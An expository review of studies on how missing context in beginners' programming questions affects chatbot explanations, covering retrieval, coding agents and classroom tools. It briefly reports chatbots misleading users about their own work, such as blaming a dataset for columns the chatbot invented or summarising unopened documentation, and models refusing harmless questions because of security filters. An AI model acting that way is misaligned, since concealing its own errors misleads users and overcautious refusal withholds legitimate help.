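The best evidence on the effect of leaving something out concerns the code itself. In *Always Provide Context* (2023), Santos, Prasad and Becker asked GPT-4 to explain error messages from beginners' Java programs, giving it either the message alone or the message and the source code. With the code, the share of perfect fixes rose from 11% to 79%, according to Salmon, Hammer and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the earlier study.

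The large difference is not surprising. If the scores in the example are text, Python reports `TypeError: '>' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'`. From this message, a model can explain that the program compared a piece of text (`str`) with a whole number (`int`). It can't tell which comparison failed, where the text came from, or whether the student should convert the scores when reading them or inside the function. A perfect fix depends on these details, but a general explanation of the message does not. Some messages do point to a single fix, such as Java's error for a missing semicolon, which may be how the model reached 11% without any code.

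The 79% is for GPT-4 in 2023, and a current model would probably do better when given the code. It is harder to see how it could do much better with the error message alone, because the message contains no more information than it did then. A student who pastes in only the message will get a general explanation of that type of error, which may be enough if the student has simply not seen it before.

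Code can also depend on code in other files or on things that are not code, such as a data file. O'Brien and colleagues describe a user who gave a chatbot the address of a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The chatbot could not open the address. It wrote a program that used columns called Month, Day and Hour, but the dataset stored the date and time together in one column. When the program failed and the user reported the error, the chatbot replied that the columns did not seem to exist and told the user to make sure the dataset had loaded correctly, without mentioning that it had made up the column names.

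A beginner who followed this advice would have looked for a fault in a file that had nothing wrong with it. The second reply's explanation of the error was misleading because the chatbot still lacked the missing fact. Another user asked for code to analyse a well-known dataset about the passengers of the Titanic, and the chatbot used the correct column names, presumably because that dataset appears so often in its training data. Guessing works well for popular examples, including many textbook exercises, but less well for a student's own project.

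### Without the error message

Students sometimes paste their code but leave out the error message. In the Hamburg experiment, students asked the chatbot to explain something they had seen or received in only 12 prompts. In five of these, the student had met an error and asked what was wrong with the code without including the message.

Salmon and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain the errors in 40 short programs without giving it the error messages. Depending on how they prompted it, it produced between 2.43 and 3.29 useful explanations for every misleading one.

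This is a much smaller problem than leaving out the code, though the two experiments used different models, programs and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Salmon and colleagues also compared only prompts that lacked the message. Some of the misleading explanations would have occurred even with the message, and the study's ratios do not show how many it would have prevented.

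Models still make mistakes when given the facts that beginners leave out, and *Dcc --help* (2023) gives a rough idea of how often. It describes a tool that automatically sends a model the code, the location of the error and the message from the compiler, the program that translates code into a form the computer can run. The explanations were conceptually accurate for 90% of the errors that the compiler caught and 75% of those that appeared while the program was running. To test whether more accurate explanations help students fix their programs, Santos and Becker (2024) compared them with ordinary compiler messages and handwritten explanations.

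An error message is valuable partly because it rules out other causes. In the example, the `TypeError` shows that the program crashed at the comparison, before it reached the misplaced `return`. Without the message, a model will probably explain the `return`. The student then moves the line, runs the program, and gets the same crash, which gives them good reason to doubt the advice even though it was correct.

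The message also contains facts that students would not think to mention. In the experiment by Salmon and colleagues, GPT-3.5 tended towards the rules of Python 3. The instruction `print "hello"` is valid in Python 2 but an error in Python 3, so a model that assumes the newer version may report a mistake the student has not made. Few beginners would think to state their version, and many would not know there is more than one.

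Of the four omissions, leaving out the error message has probably become less harmful since 2023. The message depends on the code, the input and the version of the language, so a chatbot that can run programs can often reproduce it if it has all three. If the student pastes `count_passes` without the list of scores, the chatbot will have to make up a list, probably one of numbers, on which the function does not crash.

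### Without the task or the expected output

A task description sets out what a program should do, such as "count the scores of 50 or more". An expected output is the correct result for one input. No published experiment seems to have tested how leaving either one out of beginners' requests for explanations affects the answers. There is reason to think both matter, because code can't show whether a behaviour was intended.

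Given the scores 50, 80 and 30, the function returns 0, and the student tells the chatbot that this is wrong. Two possible changes are to move `return` out of the loop and to replace `>` with `>=` so that 50 counts as a pass.

| Version of `count_passes` | Result for 50, 80, 30 |
|---|---|
| As written | 0 |
| With `return` moved | 1 |
| With `>=` | 1 |
| With both changes | 2 |

A chatbot that has only the code would almost certainly suggest moving `return`, which changes the result to 1. That is correct if a pass means more than 50. If 50 is a pass, the result should be 2, and the function is still wrong. No programmer could tell from the code alone which rule the student intended. The student could settle it by adding one sentence, either "50 is a pass" or "it should return 2".

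An expected output is less informative than a task description because a wrong program can match a single example by accident. In the third row, if the student says that the answer should be 1, changing `>` to `>=` will produce it, but the function will still stop after the first score and fail on most other lists.

The name `count_passes` helps the model a little because it suggests that the function should count something, but beginners often choose less helpful names. A model can also mistake a bug for intended behavior. If a student asks only what the function does, one accurate answer is that it returns 1 if the first score is above 50 and 0 otherwise. That answer may be what the student needs, or it may lead the student to conclude that the function is fine.

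One case in *Give me the code* (2024), an analysis of first-year students' conversations with ChatGPT, suggests what happens when students do not describe the failure. A group asked how to improve a function that was probably not working as they expected. ChatGPT recommended removing duplicated code, but the function contained none, and duplication would not have explained the fault. The students objected several times, and ChatGPT repeated the claim. Asking about improvements invites general advice on style. If the students had given an input, the result and the result they wanted, their question would at least have been about the fault, although the claim about duplicated code was false whatever they had meant.

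Another group in the same logs didn't mention that lines could contain more than two names, and the answer they received worked only for lines with two. They noticed and corrected the problem by asking about lines with more, so the omission did no harm. Lucchetti and colleagues found something similar for code generation, where missing information explained failures better than poor wording did.

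### Whether a chatbot asks

Most of these omissions would do little harm if chatbots asked for the missing information, and sometimes they do. When the students in Hamburg asked about the exercise without including it, GPT-3.5 asked them for more information. This is the easiest case, since there is almost nothing to answer without the exercise.

Missing information is harder to notice when the prompt contains enough for a plausible answer. O'Brien and colleagues examined 221 conversations in which users expected the chatbot to read something online. The chatbot plainly stated a limitation, such as being unable to browse the internet, in 25.3% of them. The researchers searched for certain phrases and missed milder warnings, for instance that a program might need adapting to the real page, so the share with some kind of warning was higher. In other conversations the chatbot responded as if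 it had read the page, and in one it listed key points from documentation it had not opened.

Even a chatbot's request for missing information can be unhelpful. One user shared links to two data files and asked for a comparison. The chatbot asked the user to attach the files, but when the user asked how, it said it could not receive files.

CodeHelp separately checked whether each query contained enough information, but a chatbot in a browser window may have no such step. Incomplete requests can also be hard to recognize. O'Brien and colleagues had planned to classify people who asked whether their program "works" as expecting the chatbot to run it, but they dropped the category because they could not agree on what such people believed. If several researchers reading the whole conversation can't agree on what a user expects, a model may well fail to identify it too.

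All of this evidence comes from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Amoozadeh and Alipour collected prompts as late as autumn 2025, but their assistant still ran on GPT-4, and they analysed only the students' side of the conversation. There seems to be no published test from 2026 of whether current chatbots ask beginners for missing facts, state an assumption, or simply answer. Researchers could run one fairly easily by taking real questions, removing one fact at a time, and recording which of these the chatbot did and whether its answer was right for the student who had asked.

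Until someone does this, the older figures are useful evidence about which facts matter, but not good estimates of how often a chatbot gives a bad answer today. Newer chatbots can often open a link or run a program, which removes some of the gaps that caused problems for users in 2023. They still have no access to a file that the student has not shared, or to a teacher's rule that 50 is a pass.

Asking students for the missing details would not help all of them, either. Shakiba and Chaffey suggest that their students rarely stated constraints because they did not yet know enough about their own projects to name them, though it is unclear from the prompts whether some students knew the constraints and did not bother to state them. A student who has understood the exercise can answer "What should the result be for 50, 80 and 30?" in a few seconds, but one who hasn't must reread the exercise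 first.

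## Questions about code spread over a whole project

A student working on a short exercise can often give a chatbot a missing fact in one sentence, such as whether 50 counts as a pass. In a larger project, the fact may be in a file the student has never opened. Students usually meet this problem when a teacher gives them an existing program to extend. In one software engineering course at the University of California San Diego, for example, they modify the code of IDLE, the editor that comes with Python. That code has about 23,500 lines in 128 files, according to *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025). A student who asks a chatbot about one function in it will probably have read little of the rest.

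### Why a snippet is not enough

Nobody could explain what `result()` in the grading program returns without seeing `clean()`, which was in another file. A snippet can also depend on settings and on a framework, which is ready-made code that runs the programmer's functions when certain events happen. Suppose a student joins a team that is writing a game and finds this class:

```python
class Shield(Item):
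    def on_pickup(self, player):
        player.health += settings.SHIELD_BONUS
        super().on_pickup(player)
```

The student pastes it into a chatbot and asks, "What happens when a player picks up a shield?" The chatbot will probably reply that the player's health goes up by the shield bonus. That is a fair description of the third line, but what happens in the game also depends on code the student hasn't pasted.

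The size of the bonus is in a settings file. The last line calls the `on_pickup` in `Item`, the class that `Shield` extends. That function might remove the shield from the map, and it might also limit the player's health to 100. No line in the snippet calls the `on_pickup` in `Shield`. The game framework presumably calls it when a player touches the shield, if it looks for a function of that name.

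| What the other files contain | Health after a player with 90 touches a shield |
|---|---|
| A bonus of 25 and no limit on health | 115 |
| A bonus of 25, and `Item` limits health to 100 | 100 |
| A bonus of 0, which a teammate set while testing | 90 |
| A bonus of 25, but the framework looks for a function called `on_collect` | 90 |

A chatbot may describe a popular framework correctly from its training data, as one did with the Titanic dataset, but it can only guess what the team's settings file and the `Item` class contain.

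The snippet is even less help if the student wants to know whether it is safe to rename `on_pickup`, because that depends on how the function fits into the project. If the framework finds the function by its name, renaming it would stop shields from adding health without producing an error message.

Models that write code have the same difficulty. In *Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that had to complete a line placing an order. It called `processData`, a function in the same file, instead of the correct function, `processPurchase`, which was defined in another file.

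### A first team project in Munich

For *Learning to Code with Context*, Borghoff, Minas and Schopp (2025) asked students at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich how AI tools had performed on a project of this kind. For most, it was their first team software project. From October to December 2024, groups of about seven turned board and card games such as Monopoly and Risk into 3D multiplayer computer games in Java. In the first two weeks they had to understand and extend a finished Battleship game, which ran on the free game engine jMonkeyEngine and served as the model for their own.

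Of the 49 students, 38 filled in a questionnaire at the end, and 34 of those had used AI tools. All 34 had used ChatGPT, and some had also used GitHub's Copilot. The students were not asked which ChatGPT model they had used. They had already passed a course in object-oriented programming, so they were not complete beginners, but most had never worked on a program of this size.

Nine students described using AI in the first two weeks to understand the Battleship code, for instance by asking it to explain snippets or how the game was organised. Six of them reported inaccurate results and two reported missing context. Students also described two uses for debugging in those weeks, and in both cases they said the AI could not take in the wider project.

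During the coding phase, 33 students used AI and 27 reported difficulties. Of the 28 who used it to write, improve or understand code, ten received incorrect code, often because the AI overlooked or misread existing classes. Six found its knowledge of their framework inadequate. Three could not give it the whole code base or a large number of classes, and two could not convey what they needed. One received code that relied on framework functions that did not exist. Borghoff and colleagues grouped the three uses together, so these numbers are not about explanations alone.

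Students reported far fewer problems with documentation. Of the 24 who used AI to write descriptions of their own classes and functions, only one reported an error. Documentation also explains code, but the code is in the prompt, and describing one function usually requires little else. Students may also have missed some errors, since a wrong description does not stop a program from running.

Borghoff and colleagues write in their introduction that the tools could almost never give helpful answers about the sample program. The survey supports a weaker claim, since many students rated AI as helpful both in the first two weeks and during coding, and 24 said that reaching similar results without it would have taken more effort. The questionnaire did not cover what the students had pasted, so it is unclear how many inaccurate answers came from missing files and how many from the model's poor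 knowledge of jMonkeyEngine.

### An assistant that looks up project files

Borghoff and colleagues then built an assistant that could look things up in the Battleship project. It ran on the university's own computers to protect students' data, and it worked in the following way:

1. Before anyone asked a question, the software converted the project's documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for passages with similar meanings.
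2. When a chat began, the assistant loaded a list of all the classes in the game.
3. When the user asked a question, the software found the document passages whose embeddings were closest to it and added them to the context.
4. If the question involved a particular class, the model could call a tool that found the right file and another that fetched its contents. A third tool listed the functions in a class, so the model could check that a function existed.
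5. The model wrote its reply from the question, the passages and the code, and could look up more files later in the conversation.

To answer a question about `Shield`, such an assistant could fetch that class and then `Item`. But if the model doesn't request the second file, its reply will be no better informed about `Item` than a reply to the pasted snippet.

The researchers tested the assistant on two tasks from the first two weeks of the course. One was to show ships as 3D models instead of boxes, keeping the box for any ship that had no model. The other was to add background music that players could switch on and off separately from the sound effects. The second task originally included a volume slider, but the researchers dropped it because the assistant consistently failed to make a working one in early trials.

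They ran each task on a model called Mistral Large with 15 settings that control how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. They then ran both tasks at a single setting on six open models with 7 billion to 236 billion parameters. This made 42 runs, one for each combination. Most of the runs produced code that needed only limited corrections.

Even so, in 14 of the 15 settings the model referred to something that did not exist in the project, usually a function that an existing class did not have. Reducing the randomness of the model's output reduced these hallucinations but rarely eliminated them. In the comparison of models, the first reply often named the right class but made up its contents. When the researchers told the model to fetch the file, it corrected itself. They left these corrected cases out of their counts, so the published numbers understate how often the first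 reply was wrong. A beginner who did not know what the class contained would have had no particular reason to ask the model to fetch the file.

Another error was almost as consistent. The text of a new menu item has to go in a separate resource file, but the reply left this step out in all 15 settings and with five of the six models. The logs showed that the resource files and the relevant documentation were in the context, but the model did not use them.

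Borghoff and colleagues did not run the same tasks without retrieval, so their experiment can't show how much it helped. They contrast the assistant's results with the complaints in their survey, but those students had used other models for other tasks. A model with 24 billion parameters gave the most usable code, and the researchers concluded that better use of the tools would help more than a change of model. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak because they ran each of the six models only once on each of two tasks, and any single result may be luck.

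Both tasks also asked for changes to code, so the results don't measure how well the assistant explains code. A model could describe the menu correctly and still leave out the resource file when asked to extend the menu. The made-up classes are more relevant to explanations, because a model that describes a file without opening it is also guessing.

### Retrieval with and without the right files

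A better test of retrieval gives the same model the same questions with and without it. Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Code Snippets*, did this with questions from Stack Overflow. They collected 1,318 questions with accepted answers, matched them to 134 open-source Java projects, and tested two models on 482 of the questions. The models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were released in mid-2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

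Each model answered first without any project files, then with two search tools. One tool searched by meaning and returned the five passages of code whose embeddings were closest to the question. The other searched a map of which functions in the project call which and which classes extend which. For a question about `Shield`, a search by meaning would probably find the class and the setting `SHIELD_BONUS`, but it could easily miss the code in `Item` that limits health, because that code never refers to shields. The map contains a direct link from `Shield` to `Item`. In a separate test with only Claude, answers scored higher with the map than with the search by meaning (6.12 against 5.66 out of 10).

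Both models also graded every answer from 1 to 10 against the accepted one. Alebachew and colleagues summarise the results as about 58% accuracy without files and about 64% with the best setup. These figures match the scores Claude gave its own answers (5.88 and 6.45), and the full results are less favourable to retrieval.

| Answers by | Graded by | Project questions, no files | Project questions, with retrieval | Unrelated questions, no files | Unrelated questions, with retrieval |
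|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude | 5.88 | 6.45 | 6.97 | 6.18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 7.21 | 7.45 | 7.99 | 6.22 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 6.77 | 4.78 | 6.96 | 3.85 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 7.08 | 5.61 | 7.13 | 4.49 |

On questions about the project, retrieval helped Claude a little and made GPT-4o considerably worse. The paper's text gives the combined setup a score of 6.07, which is the average for both models, while one of its tables gives 6.95, the average for Claude alone. The text describes 6.07 as an improvement, but the average for both models without any files was higher, at 6.73.

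The researchers matched questions to projects by searching for the project's name, and 249 of the 1,318 matches turned out to be false. They kept these questions as a control, in which the tools searched a project unrelated to the question. Scores fell for both models under both graders, by 0.8 to 3.1 points. GPT-4o also lost points on the project questions, so some of its loss must come from the setup itself. Claude gained on the project questions and lost on the unrelated ones, which suggests that irrelevant files lowered the scores.

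Irrelevant passages that resemble the question are especially likely to mislead a model. If the game's folder still contains an old file called `shield_old.py`, a search for "shield" will find it, and the chatbot may explain a version of the code that the game no longer uses. The same can happen when a student uploads the whole folder.

The models also relied heavily on memory. Claude averaged 6.59 on questions posted before its training data ended and 5.44 on later ones, and GPT-4o fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some replies repeated the accepted Stack Overflow answer almost word for word. Newer questions may be harder for other reasons, such as involving new versions of a library, but memory probably explains much of the drop. Retrieval raised Claude's average on newer questions only from 5.44 to 5.68.

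A student's own project is more like the newer questions, because no model has seen it in training. The Stack Overflow questions are otherwise a poor match, because experienced programmers wrote many of them, and Alebachew and colleagues say that some need no knowledge of the project. They also noticed, without formal analysis, that the models did well on questions about concepts and library use, and badly on questions about configuration and connecting one piece of software to another.

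### What the project files add to an answer

In *SWE-QA*, Peng, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models on questions that depend more heavily on the project. They wrote 720 questions about 15 Python projects, including the web frameworks Flask and Django. To make the questions realistic, they analysed what developers had asked in tens of thousands of reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share projects. Models drafted the questions and answers, and experienced developers corrected them. Answers draw on about three files on average, and 77.6% of the questions need more than one file.

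Six models answered the questions without any project files, with retrieval, and as agents. An agent is a model that works in repeated steps with tools. It might search for a word, open a file, notice a name it has not seen defined, and open another file. The condition without files is the closest to a student who asks about a project in a chat window. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on five qualities worth 20 points each. These are the results for GPT-5.1, the strongest model in the test:

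| Quality | No project files | One of the retrieval methods | Agent (OpenHands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.6 | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Completeness | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.6 |
| Reasoning | 11.3 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Relevance | 16.2 | 17.0 | 16.8 |
| Clarity | 16.9 | 16.3 | 15.6 |
| Total (of 100) | 61.4 | 66.8 | 70.8 |

The answers without files were worse than their total scores suggest. Without files, GPT-5.1 earned fewer than half of the points for correctness and completeness, and most of its total came from relevance, clarity and reasoning. Its answers were also clearest when it had no files, and four of the other five models wrote more clearly without files than with the OpenHands agent. Perhaps a general answer is easier to write clearly than one that has to follow a function through three files. Students who chose the clearer answer would tend to get the less accurate one.

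Working as an agent did not help every model. The smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, scored 64.9 with simple retrieval but only 57.4 with one of the two agent systems. Peng and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble planning a search and using the tools well.

Scores also varied with the type of question. With OpenHands, the models averaged 71.5 on questions about why developers made a design choice, but 61.8 on questions about how the parts of a system are organised. Reasons are often written in comments or documentation, whereas the structure of a project has to be pieced together from many files. How a part fits into the project is therefore probably one of the hardest things a beginner can ask a model, even one that can open every file.

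These projects are well known, so the models could have answered some questions from memory. In *SWE-QA-Pro*, Cai, Lyu and colleagues raise this objection to earlier tests in general. They built their own test from less popular projects and removed the questions that models could answer without seeing the code. *Code-QA-Bench* (2026) compares answers given with the code alone, with the code and its documentation, and with neither. Without the files, a model would almost certainly score lower on a student's unpublished game than it did on Flask.

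### Agents that open the files themselves

By 2026, many coding tools let a model explore a project by itself. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in one such tool, Anthropic's Claude Code. It used 500 questions that people had asked on the discussion pages of 50 GitHub projects, which averaged about 1,200 files each. All the projects dated from 2024 or later, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A checklist for each question allotted nine points to facts and one to clarity.

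The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 62.7% of the points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of perfect answers, at 27.5%. As in the test by Peng and colleagues, scores were higher for clarity than for correctness. GPT-5.2 earned the clarity point on 84.7% of the questions but only 60.3% of the points for facts.

Yang and colleagues also describe a failure they call edit bias, in which a model proposes code changes when the question calls for an explanation of the existing code. In their example, the user only had to change a setting, but the model proposed rewriting the program's source code. A student who asks how to make shields stronger could run into the same problem. The right answer is to change `SHIELD_BONUS` in the settings file, but a model that has not found the file may suggest rewriting `on_pickup`. The new code might work, which would make the bad advice harder to notice.

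Scores from different tests are not comparable. GPT-5.2 received 91.3% when Yang and colleagues graded its answers with general marks, as many earlier tests had done, but 76.3% when they used checklists. So the 62.7% does not mean that agents in 2026 were worse than the agents Peng and colleagues tested.

More recent models do much better. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes 124 questions about 11 large projects, written by professional software engineers. The agent can run the software as well as read it, and it passes a question only if its answer contains every fact on a list of about twelve. When the test first came out, the best models passed about a third of the questions. On the current leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 passes 63%, Claude Fable 5.1 passes 60% and GPT-6 Astra passes 59%. The margin of error is about five points either way, so the order of these three may be due to chance. Claude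 Opus 4.6, which gave perfect answers most often in the test by Yang and colleagues, passes 33%, so their results are a poor guide to what the strongest agents can do now.

An answer can also fail this test with eleven of twelve facts correct. The questions are far harder than most a beginner would ask, such as why a network tool matches replies to the wrong requests. A student game with a few dozen files is much easier to search. The best current agents would probably answer most questions about it correctly, though there seems to be no published test on beginners' own projects.

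Some failures are refusals rather than mistakes about code. Scale Labs found that two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused an unusual number of harmless questions because the questions triggered security filters.

### How an agent searches

The way an agent searches also affects its answers. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, compared two common designs on the 720 questions by Peng and colleagues, using three Gemini models and one Qwen model. In one design, a single agent searches an index of the project, built in advance from embeddings, and opens the files it needs. In the other, a main agent sends a helper agent to explore the project with ordinary text searches, and the helper returns a summary. Many coding tools now use helpers to keep irrelevant material away from the main agent, because models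 become less accurate as unrelated text builds up in the context.

The agent with the index answered 65.2% of the questions correctly, and the agent with a helper answered 46.2%. The gap was almost 50 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash, but between 5.6 and 10.6 for the other three models. A correct answer cost 74 cents with a helper and 32 cents with the index.

The largest group of failures with a helper, 41.8%, occurred when one agent handed work to the other. In the shield example, the helper might report that a shield adds 25 health but leave out the limit in `Item`. The main agent has not read `Item`, so it cannot notice the omission. In 91% of these handoff failures, the main agent still gave a fluent and confident answer. The agent with the index never found the right file in 53.6% of its failures, and in another 17.1% it read the right file but misreported it. In 14.9%, it told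 the user that the code they had asked about did not exist.

These results may not hold for commercial products. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used the default version of one open-source toolkit for both designs, whereas companies adapt their coding tools to their own models. Scale Labs found that the leading models did better in their own company's tools than in a general one. The results are also compatible with Peng and colleagues' finding that agents usually beat retrieval, because the software in Peng's retrieval methods chose the passages for the model, while Rafiei Oskooei's agent with the index could search again and open whole files.

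The test also favoured the index because the projects did not change, whereas students change their code all the time. If a student has just lowered the shield bonus from 25 to 10, an agent that searches yesterday's index may still say the bonus is 25, and the student may conclude that the change did not work. An agent that opens the settings file would find the new value.

### What this means in a chat window

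Agents solve much of the problem, but only for students who use them inside the project. When a student pastes `Shield` into a chatbot in a browser, even the strongest model can only guess at the team's settings. Many students still work this way. In Munich, ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, even among students who were writing a game together.

Many questions that come up during a project can be answered without its files, including those about concepts, such as what `super()` does. When Yang and colleagues checked candidate questions by hand, they discarded more than half, mostly because a model could answer them without understanding the project.

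For other questions, the student can upload the project or paste more of it. Three students in Munich found that they couldn't supply enough code, but this should now be less common because current models accept far longer prompts than those of 2024. More files are not always better, as the results for unrelated questions show, though those results come from 2024 models and it is unclear how much irrelevant files harm current ones.

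Pasting only the relevant files avoids this, if the student can identify them. For `Shield`, the student could look for names that the snippet uses but does not define. `Item` and `settings.SHIELD_BONUS` are the important ones, and a project-wide search in any code editor will find both. The student should also name the framework. These steps take a minute or two and would let the chatbot work out that a player with 90 health ends up with 100.

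The method works less well for the question about renaming `on_pickup`. The student would have to search for every use of the name, and the framework's own files may not be in the project folder. Some students will not search, because the snippet looks complete if they read `on_pickup` as an ordinary function that adds a bonus. Playing the game is a useful check. A student who picks up a shield at 90 health and sees 100 will know that a chatbot's answer of 115 was wrong, though not which file contains the limit.

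## Tools and teaching that supply missing information

Many beginners do not notice what information their prompts lack, so researchers have tried several ways to supply it. Some have replaced the empty chat box with a form, built tools that collect the code automatically, or trained models to ask for what is missing. Others have kept the ordinary chatbot and taught students to write more complete prompts.

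### A form with four boxes

CodeHelp, the tutor whose users rarely stated the result they wanted, uses a form instead of a chat window, with boxes for the language, the code, the error message and the question. The code and error boxes are optional because some questions involve neither (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023). The form reminds students what a helper needs and gives the model a more orderly prompt. Liffiton and colleagues also wanted students to practise asking technical questions.

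When a student submits the form, the software does the following:

1. It puts the four entries into two different prompts and sends both to a model at the same time.
2. One prompt checks whether the request is sufficient. The model has to reason first, then either ask for critical information that is missing or summarise the request and end with "OK".
3. The other prompt produces the main answer. It tells the model to explain any error message and the concepts involved, without writing code for the student. The software generates two versions and keeps the one that better avoids code and any topics the teacher has ruled out.
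4. If that version still contains a block of code, another prompt has a model rewrite the answer without it.
5. The student sees the answer. If the check found a gap, a request for clarification appears above it, and the software describes the answer as an "attempt". A button reopens the form with the same entries so that the student can add to them.

If a student pastes in `count_passes`, the function that stops after the first score, and writes only "Why is this wrong?", the check should request the scores the student tried and the result they expected. The student would still get an answer below that request, probably about the misplaced `return`.

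Liffiton and colleagues had CodeHelp always give an answer because its check for missing information can be mistaken, and because students could get stuck in a series of requests for clarification without receiving help. In one of their examples, a student typed only "Attribute Error" in the error box, but the code tried to use `remove` on a piece of text. CodeHelp correctly explained that text has no such function and suggested `replace`. If the tool had required the full error message, the student would have waited longer for a correct answer. However, students can skip the request for clarification and read only the answer, which may be about a different problem from theirs.

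CodeHelp ran on GPT-3.5 during the 2023 course that produced the logs. Of the 45 students who answered a survey at the end of the course, 80% agreed that the tool had helped them complete their work and 63% that it had helped them learn the material. Liffiton and colleagues did not measure how often CodeHelp's check for missing information was right, whether students added anything when it found a gap, or whether they learned more.

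The form helped students least when they could not say what their problem was. Fourteen of the 45 mentioned difficulty using the tool, and one complained about "how hard it was to ask something I do not understand". The teacher had to coach some students to describe their problems in more detail. CodeHelp also treats every request as new, because its designers believed that errors and off-topic replies become more likely as a conversation goes on. If it asks for clarification, the student has to submit the form again.

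A related experiment suggests that models of that period were poor at detecting missing information. Savelka, Denny and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Classification of Student Help Requests in Programming Courses*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the instructions that human raters had used to sort the CodeHelp requests. The test set of 1,659 requests contained 35 with no error and no meaningful question. GPT-3.5 identified about two and GPT-4 about four. Another 374 requests described what had gone wrong but not what should have happened, and GPT-3.5 classified 339 of these as describing both.

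The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 by continuing its training on a small set of 423 requests that people had already sorted. The fine-tuned model identified about 31 of the 35 empty requests and 90% of the requests that gave no intended result. This training cost about eight dollars.

The models in the experiment had to reply with a label alone, which often lowers accuracy. CodeHelp's own check, which the experiment did not test, has the model reason before it decides. Current models would probably do much better. Savelka and colleagues suggest that the form could automatically request more information when it receives certain types of question. Adding a fifth box for the expected result would be simpler and would not depend on a model detecting missing information.

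### Tools that collect the context

A plug-in for a code editor can send code to a model without the user having to copy it. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) describes one called GILT, which the researchers built for VS Code. The user highlights some lines and clicks a button, and GPT-3.5 returns a summary. The user can click other buttons for an explanation of the library functions in the code, an explanation of concepts from its subject area, or an example of how to use the functions. The plug-in writes the prompts for these buttons. Users can also type their own question, which the plug-in sends with the highlighted lines, or with the whole file if nothing is highlighted.

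The researchers tested GILT on 16 students and 16 people they called professionals, of whom 13 were researchers and only one was a software engineer. Each person spent 20 minutes changing a program that drew a chart and 20 minutes changing one that displayed a 3D scene, using GILT for one and a web search for the other. The programs worked, had no comments, and used libraries the participants did not know. Each task had four small parts, such as making a 3D rabbit sit upright on a chair.

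Participants completed more parts with GILT. Nam and colleagues put the advantage at 0.47 parts, but the type of regression they used normally gives results that describe ratios, in which case 0.47 would mean about 60% more parts. Participants were not reliably faster with GILT and did not score reliably higher on a three-question quiz about the code after each task.

The advantage was statistically significant for the professionals (estimate 0.57) but not for the students (0.29). Each group had only 16 people and the margins of error overlap widely, so these results do not show that the plug-in helped professionals more. Nam and colleagues did not test the difference between the groups because a reliable test would have needed more participants.

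The two groups did use the plug-in differently. The researchers looked at the last feature each person used before finishing or failing a part of the task.

| Last feature used | Students who succeeded | Professionals who succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A typed question | 18 of 31 (58%) | 32 of 45 (71%) |
| The summary or another button | 11 of 13 (85%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |

The students' results fit the idea that beginners gain most when they do not have to write a prompt. But 13 attempts is a very small sample, and the students chose which feature to use, so they may have clicked the buttons for the easier parts.

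The professionals and students also typed different questions. One part of the chart task depended on a shape that the program calls an "annular wedge". The term appeared several times in the code, and the professionals used it repeatedly, but no student did. One participant first asked how to "change the position of the bunny" and then, using the object's name in the program, how to "transform the bunny_mesh". A name taken from the code adds information because it tells the model which part of the program the question is about. These examples are therefore compatible with the finding by Lucchetti and colleagues that technical vocabulary made little difference.

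GILT received only a single file. If a student highlighted `result()` in the grading program, the plug-in would not send `clean()`, which is in another file. Assistants that search a whole project, such as the one Borghoff and colleagues built, are meant to find such code. GILT users also have to know what to highlight. In early trials people struggled to find the relevant lines, so the researchers made the summary the first thing a click produces.

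Newer classroom tools can also record what a student did before asking. Two students may send the same question about the same code, though one has spent five minutes debugging and the other has done nothing since the last reply. For *TutorTrace*, Barron, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a programming environment that records typing, pasting, test runs and errors. The software uses these records to infer whether a student is, for example, writing new code, fixing an error or sitting idle. They paired it with a GPT-4o tutor and used it with 480 students in four sessions of two introductory Python courses.

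In one of the courses, the researchers compared two versions of the tutor on the same ten-minute task. The morning class had the ordinary version. For the afternoon class, the software added instructions to the tutor's prompt that depended on what the student had just been doing. These are the results for the students who used the tutor:

| Measure | Ordinary tutor (48 students) | Tutor with activity data (85 students) |
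|---|---|---|
| Gaps between questions with no editing or running of code | 50.0% | 20.7% |
| Average edits between questions | 11.7 | 23.7 |
| Average runs between questions | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Students who finished the task | 33.3% | 43.5% |

The difference in finishing could easily be due to chance. The other differences are large, but Barron and colleagues did not randomly assign students to the two versions, and the classes may have differed in other ways. The study also did not measure learning. A student may have used a gap without editing to read the reply carefully and think of a good follow-up question.

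A record of activity can also mislead a tutor about who needs help. In another analysis, 97% of the 31 students who asked a question before editing or running anything went on to finish the task. Among the 21 who had worked longest and met the most errors before asking, 67% finished. The record doesn't show why students did what they did, so when a student keeps typing after an error, the software can't reliably tell whether they are fixing it or ignoring it and writing another part of the program.

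### Models trained to ask questions

Students would need neither a form nor a plug-in if the model itself asked for missing facts. Wu, Khaku and colleagues (*ClarifyCoder*, 2025) trained a model to do this when it is given a flawed description of a program to write. Their work is on generating code, so the results may not hold for explaining it.

A description of a program can be ambiguous, incomplete or inconsistent. It is ambiguous if some programs that meet its stated requirements are not what the user wants. It is incomplete if it leaves out a requirement that would rule those programs out. For example, "Count the passes" is incomplete because it doesn't give the pass mark. A description is inconsistent if no program can meet all of its requirements. "Count the scores above 50, so that 50, 80 and 30 gives 2" is inconsistent because only 80 is above 50.

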